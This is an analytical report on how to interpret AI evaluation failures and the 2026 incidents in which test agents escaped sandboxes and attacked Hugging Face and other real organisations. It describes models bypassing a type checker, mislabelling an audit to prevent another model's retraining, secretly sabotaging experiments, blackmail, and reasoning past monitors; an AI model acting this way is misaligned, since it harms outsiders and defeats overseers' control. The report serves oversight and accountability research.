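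Some of the ten failures are less benign than others. Claude Mythos Preview was overzealous about finishing its users' tasks and took aggressive actions they would not have wanted, which is a fault in the model even if it had no harmful goal. The ten were also chosen to show that benign explanations are common, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of all failures have one.

### How a forensic investigation works

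The investigators first read the model's reasoning to form rival explanations. They then work out what each explanation predicts and change one feature of the situation at a time to see which prediction holds. *Model Incrimination* applied this method in six test environments. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a type checker, a tool that looks for a certain kind of programming error, to a software library and then save its changes. The library already contained many such errors, so the checker blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions and bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors.

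The model's reasoning included remarks that fixing everything would be a lot of work, which suggested that it took the shortcut out of laziness. If so, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. Alternatively, the model might have thought it was not supposed to fix the errors. In that case, when the researchers asked what somebody else should do in the same position, it should sometimes have advised against fixing them. It never did, so the shortcut was intentional.

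It was less clear whether the model knew that its user would object. A model that knew this might try to hide what it had done, so the researchers let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it was hiding its cheating, they expected it to choose a narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, but they never saw this. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

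The strength of that last result as evidence depends on how often a guilty model would have hidden its work. If it would have done so in 30% of cheating runs, the probability of seeing no concealment in ten such runs is about 3%. If it would have done so in only 3%, the probability is 74%, and the result is very weak evidence. The model may also have suspected a test, or failed to see that a narrow review would help it. The researchers say they could easily be wrong.

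In this case the failure did reveal something about the model, which was its tendency to avoid effort. That tendency would probably appear in other programming jobs and could cost a customer a lot of money, even if the model never meant to deceive anyone.

Changing one feature at a time can mislead when several causes work together. Aditya and Gerson studied Kimi K2.5 as it improved a fundraising email for a company whose main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to investors. Removing the ethical content from the company's documents lowered the rate to 35%, but it approached zero only when the researchers removed several motives together. The model also disclosed far more to the company's board (88%) than to a reporter (29%) or a regulator (23%), which is odd if it was acting on ethics alone. Its stated reasons were a poor guide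 to its actual motives, because it endorsed many at once and did not cite the most influential one most often.

The same caution applies to the fall from 86% to 18%. The missing instruction mattered a great deal in that scenario, but perhaps only in combination with the threat, the affair and the lack of other options.

### When closer study makes a failure look worse

An investigation can also overturn an innocent explanation. In 2026 Anthropic investigated several cases in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that a setup mistake had left connected to the internet. It first described the cases as closer to operational failures, since the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

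In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The investigators showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When the investigators edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be more often but carried on. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live stopped it from using the same route.

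Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and counts both as misalignment. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The case is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake, because the model held a convenient false belief and never systematically tested it. We usually hold people partly responsible when they reason this way.

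*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) gives a cleaner example of a change to the test that produced evidence against the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to audit another model and report whether it had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused to, so the correct label was "non-compliant", but the auditor knew that this label would lead to retraining that removed the refusal. It gave the wrong label in all ten runs. The researchers then reversed the consequences, so that the label "compliant" would count against refusals, and the wrong labels disappeared. The auditor's label depended on its consequences, which is hard to explain as confusion about the facts.

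### The case for contrived tests

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has defended the blackmail test as an existence proof. Anthropic had worked hard to train its models not to do such things, even in unrealistic situations, and the training had failed. One counterexample refutes the claim that the best current methods guarantee a model that never acts so badly. It does not show why the model resorted to blackmail or how often this would happen in practice.

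The writer nostalgebraist replied that the scenario was so bizarre that it was unclear what its real equivalent would be, or whether the model's act would be wrong there. This is a good objection to treating 96% as a forecast, but it is less persuasive against treating the result as evidence that a model can behave this way, because it is hard to think of a workplace where blackmailing a colleague over an affair would be right.

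Rare situations also become likely when enough people use a model. If one session in ten million resembled the blackmail scenario and the model blackmailed someone in 18% of those, a billion sessions would produce about 18 cases. Lynch and colleagues describe a similar incident that happened outside a test. After a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's proposed code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

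Contrived tests can also show how a model generalises, or how it applies its training to situations its developers did not foresee. Trying many odd situations shows which ones lead to harm. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures in this way, and they warn that the failure rates they found are not a fair ranking of models. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Leaving aside Kimi K2.6, the other ten models did so in none of 200 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often said it might be in a test, so it may have been treating the laboratory as another puzzle. But when a simulated colleague questioned it after one run, it admitted that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection.

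A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes the situation for an exercise does the same damage as one that intends harm. If a model treats strange situations as exercises, its developer should worry about how it will act in any real situation that looks strange.

A long record of benign explanations may also make a true warning harder to believe. Someone who started with no opinion and then learned that ten out of ten alarming cases were benign might, by a standard rule of thumb, put the probability that the next one is misalignment at 1 in 12. Raising that to 50% would take evidence 11 times as probable under misalignment as under a mistake. Exaggerated stories about AI behaviour make this problem worse. So does the possibility that a capable misaligned model would choose acts it could pass off as mistakes, since its record would then look much like those ten cases.

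The blackmail test also gave Anthropic a fault to correct. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on it, the best possible result. But a pass, like a failure, may reflect the test rather than the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model directly on cases like the test improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas also brought the score close to zero. That result is more reassuring because the training was less like the test.

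### Safeguards on or off

An outsider also needs to know whether the testers ran the model with its release safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results with and without those safeguards. For a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon, each combination of the two results has a different implication for release.

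| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What it implies for release |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | It still helps | The danger is present now, and the company needs better safeguards before release |
| The model has the ability | It does not help | Release depends on the safeguards holding and on nobody stealing the model |
| The model lacks the ability | It does not help | The present danger is low, but the safeguards may be too weak for a more capable model |
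| The model lacks the ability | It tries to help | The present danger is low, but the safeguards do not work |

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and o1. The models had similar knowledge of dangerous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with half of the harmful requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would not have shown this difference. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability from questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal.

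If a company lets anyone download a model, the test result without safeguards matters most, because users can remove refusals by further training and don't have to run the company's filters. If the company keeps the model on its own computers, the result with safeguards is more relevant, but safeguards that stop most attempts are not enough. Suppose a model without safeguards succeeds at a harmful task in 60% of attempts, and the safeguards stop 95% of those. Only 3% of attempts then succeed, but someone who can make 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success. The company also has to notice the failed attempts and cut that person off.

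Tests of harmful tendencies are harder to divide in this way. Refusal training helps shape a model's behaviour, so removing it may produce a model that no customer will use. An external monitor is easier to switch on and off.

The exercises in which Claude models attacked real systems ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests. Anthropic later checked the three main incidents against its safeguards. The filters on a released model would have blocked all three, and the system that blocks dangerous actions by Anthropic's programming agent would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because Claude Mythos 5 had argued convincingly in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that catches 95% of staged misbehaviour may catch much less when the model has convinced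 itself that nobody can get hurt.

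## Who found the test incidents of summer 2026, and when?

The argument that a failed safety evaluation shows oversight works depends on the testers having found the problem. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that AI models had attacked real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. They published enough dates to check whether the testers found these attacks.

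All three had switched off some of the usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so safety depended on the test environment and the people monitoring it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for solutions or clues about the scoring.

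In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

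In August OpenAI published a detailed chronology. The table combines it with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What people did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed |
| June 27 | Agents probed OpenAI's research network and set off an alert | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
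| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded an internal software service that they had taken over | OpenAI opened a security incident, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet | Nobody noticed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and shut them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that unknown AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
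| July 19 | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research network and set off another alert | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies connected the incidents |
| July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. It ended the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it, all without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data, unaware that the intruders were its own agents. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found. Willison, who drew up a timeline from OpenAI's talk at a security conference, noted that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because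 of the attack.

Hugging Face's detection had flaws too. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security systems raised alarms during the attack, but nobody connected them in time. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. It still shut the agents out six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

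In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI deserves some credit for the discovery, because its alert on July 19 did not depend on Hugging Face's announcement, and the files its investigators then found would probably have led them to Hugging Face anyway.

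However, the agents set off that alert with a separate, later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face intrusion because its monitoring detected this second attack, and the alert would not have sounded if the agents had stopped after the first.

### Why did nobody connect the early signs?

OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face. It missed them partly because different people held different pieces of information. In late May, a team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet use. The responders who investigated the alert on June 27 also identified the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. The pilots' reports about the Boeing 757 had failed to reach the right people in much the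 same way.

The responders on July 5 also treated the incident mainly as a software weakness. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and reported one of them to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, which was one of the clearest signs of the underlying problem. The responders did not change the agents' readiness to cheat or remove the impossible tasks that encouraged it. Within about a day of the tests resuming, OpenAI's agents were again exchanging messages and using the internet.

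The warnings may have been harder to recognise because probing the network, which is alarming in an ordinary office, can look like a model doing its job during a hacking test. This might explain why the staff on duty let the run continue on June 27.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of AI programming agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

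That estimate is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it applies to the monitors OpenAI had in late August, after weeks of studying this incident. Paging the security team also might not have ended the attack, because in June staff had investigated an alert about the same evaluation and decided they did not need to stop it.

The alerts from late May and June 27 may not have stood out at the time, because a large company's security staff deal with many alerts that turn out to be harmless. The July 5 incident is harder to excuse, because by then responders had evidence that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

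Most of this account of who knew what depends on OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on July 7 to 13, and their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier training incidents. The later dates have some outside support. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of July 18 and 19. OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is also fairly credible because it includes an embarrassing admission that staff found the message board in June and let the run continue.

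### Anthropic's search through old tests

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

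The models had been interacting with a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company knew it was open until the review. In the most damaging incident, Claude took credentials from a real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data.

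When Anthropic published its findings on July 30, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They might never have found out, whereas Hugging Face would have known about the attack on it even if OpenAI had never looked. In the incident where Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, the public code library's security system removed the software after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic did not learn of the incident until its review.

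Casual checking would probably have missed the incidents. Someone at Anthropic who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read more than 15,000 for an even chance. A systematic search found all three incidents in about a day, so most of the roughly three-month delay came before anyone decided to search.

The review is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's oversight was working in late July. A careless company would have been much less likely to search so many old runs after a competitor's accident, and even less likely to publish what it found. But it is also evidence that the company's routine checks had been failing since April. Anthropic acknowledged that testing the connections beforehand, monitoring the runs live, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have revealed the problem sooner.

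### Did the newer models behave better?

The three incidents involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked the same company in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 suspected early on that it was using the real internet, but then convinced itself that it wasn't.

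The newest, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then found that the application belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic said this pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and that it would need more testing to be confident. The warning is justified, because only one of the six runs ended with the model stopping because it had recognised a real target. If the models did not differ and each run was equally likely to be the one that stopped, there would still be a 1 in 6 chance that it was the newest model's only run.

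The models also faced different scenarios with different clues, so the newest model may have come across a more obvious one. It stopped only after it had broken into a real company's application. Nobody at Anthropic noticed even this run, the best-behaved of the six, until July.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access to download tools, so there was no escape to detect. Between July 25 and July 28, some agents used that access to target real people and organisations. The institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In early August, AISI's *Incident Report* described 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs.

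Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind, so these counts do not represent 19 separate failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reused a credential that another company's model had left in public. Comparing the two models' rates would therefore be unreliable, despite the large gap between nine in 43 and one in 35.

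On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

AISI responded much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the agents had been active for about three days before the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. Its general security monitoring caught the agent because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the software project. Since AISI allowed ordinary internet use, the same monitoring might have missed an agent that didn't need Tor.

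AISI had also started these runs four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It could not have known about Anthropic's findings, which were still unpublished, but it had a recent public example of what agents might do in a hacking test if they reached the internet. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

On August 4, the day after AISI told OpenAI about the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI (2026) disclosed them along with another incident, which Irregular had reported to it on July 29. OpenAI models had also reached the internet because of a mistake in a test environment. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Anthropic had alerted Irregular to its own incidents only two days before Irregular informed OpenAI.

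### Which kind of oversight worked?

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recognised the attack first | Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI, though an outside maintainer rejected the malicious code |
| How long the tester took | Nine days from the break-in at Hugging Face | About three months for the earliest incident | About three days |
| Harm before the tester knew | Agents took credentials and private data | Claude took credentials and got into private data | None that AISI has found |
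| What revealed it to the tester | An alert about a different attack | A deliberate search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | A general security alert |

AISI's case best supports the claim that oversight finds problems. The alert came from a system the institute had set up to detect suspicious traffic, though not designed for incidents like this one, and staff understood the alert almost immediately. Anthropic found its incidents easily once it searched, but its ordinary testing had missed them. OpenAI's monitoring found the problem in a narrow sense, because it raised alarms on June 27 and July 5, before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody who could have prevented the attack understood what the alarms meant.

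The evidence that oversight stops problems before they do harm is weaker. Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems. OpenAI's responders interrupted a later attack on OpenAI's network, but only after agents had gained administrator control of part of it. Anthropic's oversight stopped none of its three incidents. AISI did cut its agents off before they did any known damage, but the most serious attempt failed because an outsider was suspicious. AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

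In early July, OpenAI tried to correct the cause by fixing the weaknesses it knew about. The same kind of test then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had found other weaknesses. Anthropic and AISI had only begun to make changes when they published their reports.

Some of these discoveries led to others. Hugging Face's detection, OpenAI's alert on July 19 and AISI's alert do not appear to have depended on one another, but Anthropic began its search in response to OpenAI's disclosure. That search led Anthropic to alert Irregular, which soon afterwards informed OpenAI of another incident. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have searched its records that summer, and its incidents from April might still be unknown.

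Other developers may have similar incidents in their own records, and Anthropic urged them to carry out the same kind of review. If a company does not, its lack of reported incidents would be poor evidence that its tests had stayed contained, because any organisations its models had broken into might not have noticed either.

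## What do AI companies gain or lose by how they describe a failure?

OpenAI and Anthropic published enough detail about the summer's incidents for outsiders to work out who knew what, but most people heard only the companies' own descriptions or a journalist's summary of them. Those descriptions could encourage people to see the incidents as evidence of danger or as evidence that oversight works. The companies' sales, reputations and legal liability depended partly on which view people adopted.

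### From "partner" to "warning shot"

OpenAI announced the attack on July 21 under the title "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The two companies were working together by then, but the title didn't mention that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. An aggregator's summary, NeuronFeed's *OpenAI and Hugging Face reveal security incident during model evaluation*, described the companies as doing "joint evaluation work" and credited both with containing the breach early. The error was the aggregator's, since OpenAI's announcement said its own models were responsible, but the title made it easy to misread the incident this way.

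Combs collected critics' reactions in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". In her account, Hugging Face caught an intruder and then found out that it was OpenAI, which is slightly unfair because OpenAI made the connection. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute imagined a chemical company announcing that a potent new product had eaten through its container and spilt into the surrounding community. He said people would demand accountability rather than marvel at the chemical.

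OpenAI's post made its models look impressive. It described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of the models' growing hacking skill, and encouraged security teams to apply for access. The agents had found several previously unknown software flaws, so the claim about their capabilities was accurate. But they had also used 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, which took less skill. OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated", although agents in earlier training runs had reached the internet in late May through the same package service that the environment relied on.

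OpenAI changed its description of one model within a week. On July 21 it attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like a product awaiting release. On July 28 it explained that this model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part. The second claim was true only because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model.

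By then AI executives were publicly asking for more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). In its much franker August report, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Journalists had been using the phrase "warning shot" since the day after the first announcement, when Fortune published *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

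The published facts support the main idea behind the phrase "warning shot", that agents with weak safeguards can now get around technical controls and attack outsiders. But a warning shot is meant to miss, and these agents hit Hugging Face. The phrase also makes the attack sound like the first warning, when OpenAI had already failed to act adequately on three others: the message board in May, the alert in June and the outage in early July.

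The phrase "for the world" also spreads responsibility beyond OpenAI. Other developers may soon have equally capable models, as OpenAI predicted, but OpenAI ran these tests without its usual monitors and let them continue after an alert. It also wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people did tell them to find and exploit software weaknesses, with reduced safeguards.

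*The Washington Post*'s editorial writers objected to a different word, "escape". In a passage that Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* quotes, they argued that "lab leak" was more accurate because a leak puts the responsibility on those who failed to prevent it. "Escape" does draw attention away from those people, but "leak" understates what was alarming about the models, because OpenAI's agents searched for a way out and a virus does not.

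### Anthropic's "cautious optimism"

Anthropic published its account on July 30, six days after identifying its three incidents. It judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Good evidence supported this description. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and instructed them to break into a target, and it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

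The same post contained evidence against that explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its malicious package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then tried to get money for a phone number so that it could open the accounts it needed, before finding an email provider that did not ask for one. Anthropic conceded that going to such lengths was not ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. After a later investigation, it classed the behaviour as misalignment. Anthropic had reasonably cautioned that its first account reflected its understanding at the time, but it could have reported the facts without yet choosing a cause.

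Anthropic also called its search a "proactive review". That description is fair with respect to the victims, but less so with respect to OpenAI, whose disclosure prompted the search, as Anthropic acknowledged. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* thought the post read as if Anthropic was trying to measure itself against OpenAI.

The post did end with a list of differences from OpenAI's case, which Anthropic said gave it "cautious optimism". One was that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Claude had used an open path. This difference makes Claude look less dangerous but Anthropic's oversight look worse, because nobody had checked for about three months whether the path was closed. It is also weak evidence about Claude, because the incident doesn't show whether Claude would have exploited a flaw if the path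 had been closed.

Anthropic planned to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 attack, and it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. Transcripts are more useful to outsiders than the company's wording because outsiders can use them to check its description.

### Who benefits from each reading?

A company can gain by describing a failed evaluation as evidence that oversight works, because customers are more likely to trust a company that finds and fixes its own problems. DRJ, a trade publication on disaster recovery, published an argument that Anthropic's warnings about its models serve as "fear marketing" to three groups: heads of security, who appreciate a supplier that thinks about threats; compliance teams, who need documents showing that somebody considered the danger before they can sign a contract; and policymakers and journalists,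 who spread the story.

A company can also gain by describing a failure as evidence of danger. A model that can break into a well-defended company is evidently good at computer security, and a developer that warns of danger may gain influence over the laws that follow. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

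Results can be true even when a company publicizes them to persuade policymakers, just as a fire service can film a real fire to frighten people into buying smoke alarms. But readers will probably hear more about blackmail than about duller failures, such as an agent that quietly skips its checks, even if the duller failures do more damage.

The two readings appeal to different audiences, and a company may want both at once. It may want investors to believe that its models are extraordinarily powerful and customers to believe that the model on sale is under control. Advertising danger can also draw criticism from legislators, which a company that wanted only publicity for its model's power might not welcome. Senator Chris Murphy, for example, responded to OpenAI's disclosure by saying it should scare everyone, as should "how flippant the company has been".

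### Is disclosure a form of advertising?

Critics accused Anthropic of marketing in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and described the blackmail test. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* cites Andrew Deck of the Nieman Journalism Lab, who noted that some critics saw the company's safety disclosures as "spin" meant to make the model seem more capable and the company more responsible than OpenAI. Deck pointed to Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, who wrote that Anthropic was getting "exactly what it hoped for" in breathless coverage of role-playing systems that indulged the fantasy that they were "just a little dangerous".

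This criticism combines two accusations, that companies publish failures for the publicity and that they design tests to produce alarming failures that mean little. The earlier invented example of 1,000 models shows why the difference matters. There, a reader starts with a 20% probability that a model is dangerous and a 50% probability that its developer's oversight works.

| What the reader assumes | Danger after a reported failure | Working oversight after a reported failure |
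|---|---|---|
| The original example | 62.5% | 75% |
| Companies with poor oversight report failures three times as often, for the publicity | 58% | 50% |
| In addition, the tests are so contrived that half of all safe models have a reported failure | 26% | 52% |

If only the first accusation is true, a reported failure is no longer evidence of good oversight, because careless companies publish failures as readily as careful ones. It is still strong evidence of danger, so it is a mistake to dismiss an alarming result merely because the company profits from it. If the second accusation is also true, the failure is weak evidence of either. Howley's remark about role-playing supports the second accusation. The follow-up with 16 models is evidence against its extreme form, because blackmail rates differed so much between models.

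Anthropic faced a backlash on social media after reporting that its model might alert the authorities to wrongdoing by users, and some people said the results made them distrust the company. Goldman (2025) gave the main reply to the critics in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, where she worried that other developers would respond by disclosing less. She noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late.

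Those two examples cannot show that the backlash caused silence, because they date from March and April 2025 and the backlash came in late May. If anything, they suggest that companies had reasons to publish little even before anyone criticised Anthropic for publishing a lot. The worry is still sensible, because a company has less reason to test for blackmail if reporting it brings a week of hostile headlines and not testing brings none.

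Critics can avoid teaching that lesson by criticizing the description rather than the disclosure. They can object to OpenAI's title and still credit the company for admitting that staff had seen the message board in May. Goldman also wanted more context, arguing that headlines about an evil AI help nobody. She quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert, who said the people who need this information are a small group that follows the technology closely. That may be true of a 120-page system card, but a company writes its title and opening paragraph for readers outside that group.

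Some plain descriptions of a failure do justice to both readings. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its researcher Sam Bowman wrote, in a statement reproduced by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that the company had caught most of the problems early enough to reduce them during training. None was "totally gone in the final model", he wrote, but they were now "delicate and difficult to elicit". He added that some were old behaviours that Anthropic had only just learned to look for. A reader could find the early detection reassuring and still wonder whether the behaviours had become rare or only harder to find. Bowman was right to leave that question open, because Anthropic had not settled it.

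### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work or results as better for safety than they are. Writers on AI safety were using the term, modelled on "greenwashing", by 2022. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave it a more technical use. The paper compared models' scores on many safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that the two often rose together. A test of truthfulness, for instance, may mostly reward knowing more facts. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

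People now use the idea more loosely, about a company's whole reputation. When Anthropic amended a core safety principle, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports her view that Anthropic had focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on everyday errors and misuse. This is partly a disagreement about which harms matter most, which no system card could settle.

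The narrower charge that a company's summary misrepresents its own data is easier to check, because anyone can compare the two. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did this for Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which they compared with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the card reported several declines in safety but gave them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

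In the most striking of these declines, AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test and evaluate it. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injections, and the handling of self-harm risks had declined. A sevenfold increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, so readers need the underlying rates to know how alarming it is. Either way, a summary meant to inform people about safety should feature it prominently.

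The Simula researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considered the problem common to the leading developers. They also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compared with others and about test data that had leaked into training. A company that publishes a decline in safety gives its critics the evidence they need to criticise how it presented the decline. If Anthropic had left out AISI's result, the card would have been more misleading but harder to criticise.

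The analysis also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. After widespread criticism, Anthropic reversed its position on what appears to be the same safeguard. According to The Daily AI Digest, the company called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model. The apology did not address how the card had presented the declines in safety.

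### What happens to companies that admit a weakness

Researchers have better data on candour in accounting than in AI. In the United States, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies and their auditors to report each year whether the company's internal financial controls work. These controls are meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. A company that admits a "material weakness" in them is a little like a developer that admits a weakness in its safety testing.

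Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, studied companies that had to restate, or correct, their published accounts. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of the 659 companies had reported weak controls beforehand and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 admitted the weakness only when they made the correction. So only 30% of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness did so in time to warn investors.

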